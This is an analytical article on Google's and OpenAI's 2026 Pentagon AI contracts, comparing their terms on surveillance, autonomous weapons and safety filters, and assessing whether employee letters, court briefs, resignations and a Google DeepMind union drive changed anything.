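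Google must also help the government adjust the company's safety filters on request. The military has a sensible reason to want this, since filters designed for the public can block legitimate questions about weapons or targets. But filters are also among the few protections that still work on a network the supplier can't see, and this clause lets the Pentagon ask Google to loosen them. OpenAI says it kept the right to decide whether to loosen its own filters.

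### Google's defence and the drone contest

Google described the agreement as an amendment to an existing contract that gives the Pentagon access to its models through a standard software interface. Spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" supporting national security. She also said it remained committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*.

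Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, answered the protest in a memo to staff on 28 April. *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* quotes his argument that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". He has a point, since a supplier that leaves gives up whatever influence it had. But Google had accepted terms that gave it no veto and, as far as outsiders know, no way to observe how the Pentagon used its models. Walker's argument would be more convincing if Google had shown what influence it gained by staying.

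Google had already withdrawn from one military project before the letter existed, so the letter cannot have caused that decision. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice, but on 11 February it told the government that it was pulling out. It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

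The withdrawal suggests that Google still distinguished between building a weapons system and selling a general-purpose model. That distinction matters for responsibility, since engineers who build a drone controller know what it is for. It matters less for how the military uses AI, because the Pentagon can apply a general model to many of the same tasks, and Google's contract contains only advisory language against using it for autonomous weapons without human oversight.

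On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google. In its statement, which MLex carried in *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), the Pentagon described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

The table compares the two companies' terms with what the letter's signers and Anthropic had wanted. The OpenAI column is based on clauses and descriptions that OpenAI published, and the Google column on press reports.

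| | The letter | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's terms | Google's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mass domestic surveillance** | Refuse | Ban, even where legal | Ban on "intentional" domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | "Should not be used for" |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Refuse killing without human oversight | Ban on fully autonomous weapons until models are reliable enough | Ban only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; cloud only | "Should not be used for", without "appropriate" human oversight |
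| **Other lawful uses** | No objection | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Control of safety filters** | Not mentioned | Anthropic trains limits into Claude but cannot alter it after deployment | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help adjust them on request |

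## Did the employees' action change anything?

No published evidence shows that the letter changed a decision at Google, OpenAI or the Pentagon. The strongest case for its influence is OpenAI's amendment of 2 March, but OpenAI was under several other pressures to make that change. A court brief that employees of both companies filed on 9 March reportedly made some Pentagon officials warier of Google, though Google still signed its deal seven weeks later.

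### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause four days after the letter opened for signature. In the meantime, customers had begun boycotting ChatGPT, journalists and outside lawyers had criticised the contract in detail, and some of OpenAI's own staff had objected. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, lists staff dissent, the boycotts and a senior resignation as the backlash that led Altman to apologise and renegotiate. She does not separate the staff's influence from the rest, and neither do other accounts of the renegotiation. The resignation probably should not be on that list, since Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, announced it on 7 March, after the amendment.

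OpenAI's amendment seems to respond more to the reporters and lawyers who had read the contract than to the employees who signed the letter. OpenAI added a reference to commercially acquired data, which the reporters and lawyers had noticed was missing and the signers had never mentioned. The signers had asked for a limit on autonomous weapons, and OpenAI did not change that clause. Staff may still have mattered, because Altman felt he had to explain himself to them and could lose them. But by then they were objecting to a deal the company had already made, and hardly any more of them were signing the letter.

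The letter may also have influenced Altman's memo of 26 February, in which he endorsed Anthropic's red lines. More than 40 OpenAI employees had signed the letter by 5:30 p.m. that day, before the memo went out in the evening. But Altman also used the memo to describe the contract he wanted, and he had his own reasons to tell staff where he stood in the middle of a negotiation.

### The court brief

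Hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 OpenAI and Google employees asked the California court to accept an amicus brief, a legal argument from people who are not parties to the case. They acted in their personal capacities, according to *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Dean, who had probably not signed the letter, was the best-known name on the brief.

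The employees called the supply-chain risk designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power", according to the technology news site OnMSFT. They said that AI developers often put technical and contractual limits on their systems to prevent misuse, and argued that the Pentagon had other options if it disliked Anthropic's. *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards* (Zeff, 2026) quotes their warning that punishing Anthropic would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness".

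Like the technology founders' letter, this argument is slightly at odds with "We Will Not Be Divided", since the Pentagon's most obvious option was to buy from a competitor. An employee could consistently believe that the Pentagon is free to buy elsewhere and that their own company should turn it down. But the brief asked much less of Google and OpenAI than "We Will Not Be Divided" did.

On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. Two people familiar with the discussions attributed this to Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. A former official said that the Google signatures on the new brief had increased the concern, and that some in the administration feared Google would agree to broad use of its AI and then back out again.

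This is the most direct evidence that employees affected anything, although it rests on one anonymous former official and concerns the brief rather than the letter. The effect was also only on the Pentagon's mood, and the Pentagon bought the product anyway. It may even have hurt the employees' cause. Public protest can make a buyer want tighter control, and a Pentagon that feared a repeat of 2018 had good reason to insist on the clauses that deny Google a veto and require its help in adjusting safety filters. No source says that those clauses came about this way.

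Employees of both companies returned to the same court in June. *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that they described the risks of lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight to support Anthropic's argument that the government had acted arbitrarily. Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. The briefs probably contributed little to that ruling, because a finding of retaliation depends on why officials acted, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of officials' motives.

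### A campaign inside Google DeepMind

The fullest account of an attempt to stop Google's deal is *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind. Turner took part in the events he describes and has strong views about his former bosses, and outsiders cannot check much of what he recounts about private messages and meetings.

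Turner thought Google would barely notice if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit. AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace, so he set out to win over one of them, Dean, who co-led the Gemini project and had signed a 2018 pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In late February Turner organised a petition urging Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it within a day or two. The petition asked for protections only for Americans, in line with Anthropic's red lines. Turner later regretted this because he felt he had given up too much before any bargaining began.

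He had first imagined recruiting ten hard-to-replace people, but came to think large groups were fragile. If several senior researchers told Pichai they would leave, Google could offer them retention bonuses of, say, $15 million each. A few would accept, and the others would then give up too, because they would be unsure of their colleagues and have no hope of winning alone.

Suppose each of ten researchers independently has an 80% chance of turning down the bonus. The chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if seven departures were enough to worry Google, the group would have about an 88% chance of reaching that number, compared with the 80% chance that one person holds out. Turner's argument therefore works only if the first researchers to accept the bonus lead the others to accept it too. That is plausible where people can only guess at each other's resolve, which is the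 problem the letter's organisers were trying to solve.

International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report, gives some independent support for Turner's view of who has power. It describes a small group of elite researchers with unusual influence over company policy, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. People that rich might not be very tempted by $15 million, which weakens his argument about bonuses.

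Dean signed the March brief after Turner approached him, and Turner says he was responsible for 8 of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. Turner brought a 25-page proposal to lunch with Dean on 17 March. It set out contract terms that would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, but allow uses such as missile defence. A review body chosen by the chief scientist would advise on contracts. Google's leaders could overrule it, but would have to disclose any overruling to AI staff in a yearly report. Dean did not take up the idea of heading the review body.

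In April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Their junior colleagues reviewed it and seemed enthusiastic, but the senior staff never gave him an answer. Meanwhile, managers had been assuring him that Google would not accept "all lawful uses" terms. He learned of the deal late one night from a group chat.

Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have won at least one binding limit in the contract. OpenAI's deal supports this guess, since it shows that the Pentagon would accept some binding language. But Dean may have pushed in private and lost, or Pichai may have feared the government more than he feared losing Dean. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, and says that Google should then have walked away. So his plan depended on an executive being willing to lose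 the contract, and he never found out whether Dean's departure would have made one willing.

### Resignations

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Kalinowski's reasons for leaving OpenAI. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

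At Google, Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, resigned the same month, writing that he hoped management would rediscover "its moral compass". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that Mayrhofer considered the decision "unavoidable". He planned to work out his notice until August but immediately stop any AI work the Pentagon deal might cover. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) also quotes him acknowledging that he was "quite privileged". As a tenured academic in the EU, he did not depend on his Google salary, and he knew that many colleagues did.

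Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after Google's Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026) interviewed her for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* and found that the deal was only one of her reasons. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military, and had come to believe that racing to deploy general-purpose AI would do more harm than good. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, she had complained in the spring that Google responded to worried staff by asking them to trust its leaders.

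Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues. Turner welcomed his departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but accepted that no public information connects it to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* doesn't connect the two either, although it mentions that several other employees had publicly resigned over the deal.

All the Google resignations came after the company had signed, so they could not have influenced that decision. They may make executives more careful next time, but people who have left can no longer threaten to leave, and Turner's strategy had depended on making that threat early.

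No public reports describe either company punishing anyone for signing the letter. Staff at Google DeepMind still had reason to be careful, because their employment contracts bar them for life from disparaging the company. Liguori published the clause when she resigned. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, an article sympathetic to the protesters, writes that the company is now looking to amend it retroactively as a result. If so, one departing engineer won a clearer concession than any of the letters did, though it concerns what staff may say about Google, not the Pentagon contract.

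### Why did it work in 2018?

The protest against Project Maven had far more signers, but Google had also changed by 2026. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had learned from Maven and shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that employees had used to organise. A Google DeepMind researcher told the same reporter that many colleagues had never heard of the Pentagon deal because management hadn't announced it.

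Google could also point to competitors that had accepted similar terms and what had happened to Anthropic when it refused. Staff had far less time to campaign than in 2018, with only hours after the April letter to Pichai rather than months.

Even the successful protest did not stop the military work. Google changed its decision, but Amazon and Microsoft took it over. The protest had a longer effect on Google's reputation, which still worried Pentagon officials eight years later.

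| Letter | Signers | Addressed to | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Project Maven letter**, spring 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees | Google | Cancel a drone-imagery project and never build technology for warfare |
| **"A Right to Warn"**, June 2024 | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | AI companies | Let staff speak publicly about risks |
| **"We Will Not Be Divided"**, February 2026 | 894 employees of Google and OpenAI | Google and OpenAI | Refuse two military uses |
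| **Letter to Pichai**, April 2026 | More than 600 Google employees | Google | Refuse all classified work |
| **"Pacing the Frontier"**, July 2026 | 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta | US government | Help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary |

Almost two years before "We Will Not Be Divided," people from competing AI companies published a joint letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." It asked companies to stop enforcing clauses that forbid criticism, the kind Liguori later exposed at Google DeepMind. But it had only 13 signers, and most had already left the company they were writing about. The 2026 letter had far more signers, and they were current employees who risked losing their jobs.

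"Pacing the Frontier" attracted even more signers, and much more senior ones. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The signers asked Washington to support work on tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. An executive could sign that without giving up a customer. Employees who ask their own company to turn down the Pentagon are asking it to give up much more, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to how much pressure each letter applied.

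### The union drive

Turner concluded from his defeat that society cannot rely on ethical individuals to stand firm under pressure. He wants binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that executives cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Hassabis had once hoped to guarantee safety without requiring trust, but later relied on personal trust and on being included in decisions. Turner thinks the Pentagon contract shows that being included achieved little.

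Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist still at Google DeepMind, also argues against relying on trust in his essay "Trust is not Governance", and calls for union recognition and binding oversight. Recognition would give ordinary staff some power without a celebrated executive having to risk his job for them. A ballot would also show employees how many of their colleagues are on their side, and a bonus for a few star employees could not undo the result.

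The union drive began in February 2025, after Google dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance, so the letter did not start it, but the Pentagon deal gave it momentum. In early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at Google DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to Fortune (2026). Only existing union members were counted in that figure. They asked the company to recognise both the CWU and another union, Unite, and wanted it to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel.

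Google declined to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that this gave the two sides 20 working days, which they could extend, before the unions could turn to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can force an employer to recognise a union. The unions applied to the committee on 12 November. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU official as saying management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith throughout and listened to employees on both sides.

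Bot Mutiny puts the number of staff covered at roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the London office. Organisers want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Management argues that the union could legally negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. This argument is strong, because when the committee imposes recognition, British law requires an employer to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to discuss more, but winning the ballot would not oblige it to negotiate about work for the Pentagon.

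Organisers could still use the union to apply pressure in other ways. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant maintenance and that companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think a strike was close. In early December the organisers expected a ballot within months and hoped that more than half of the staff would vote.
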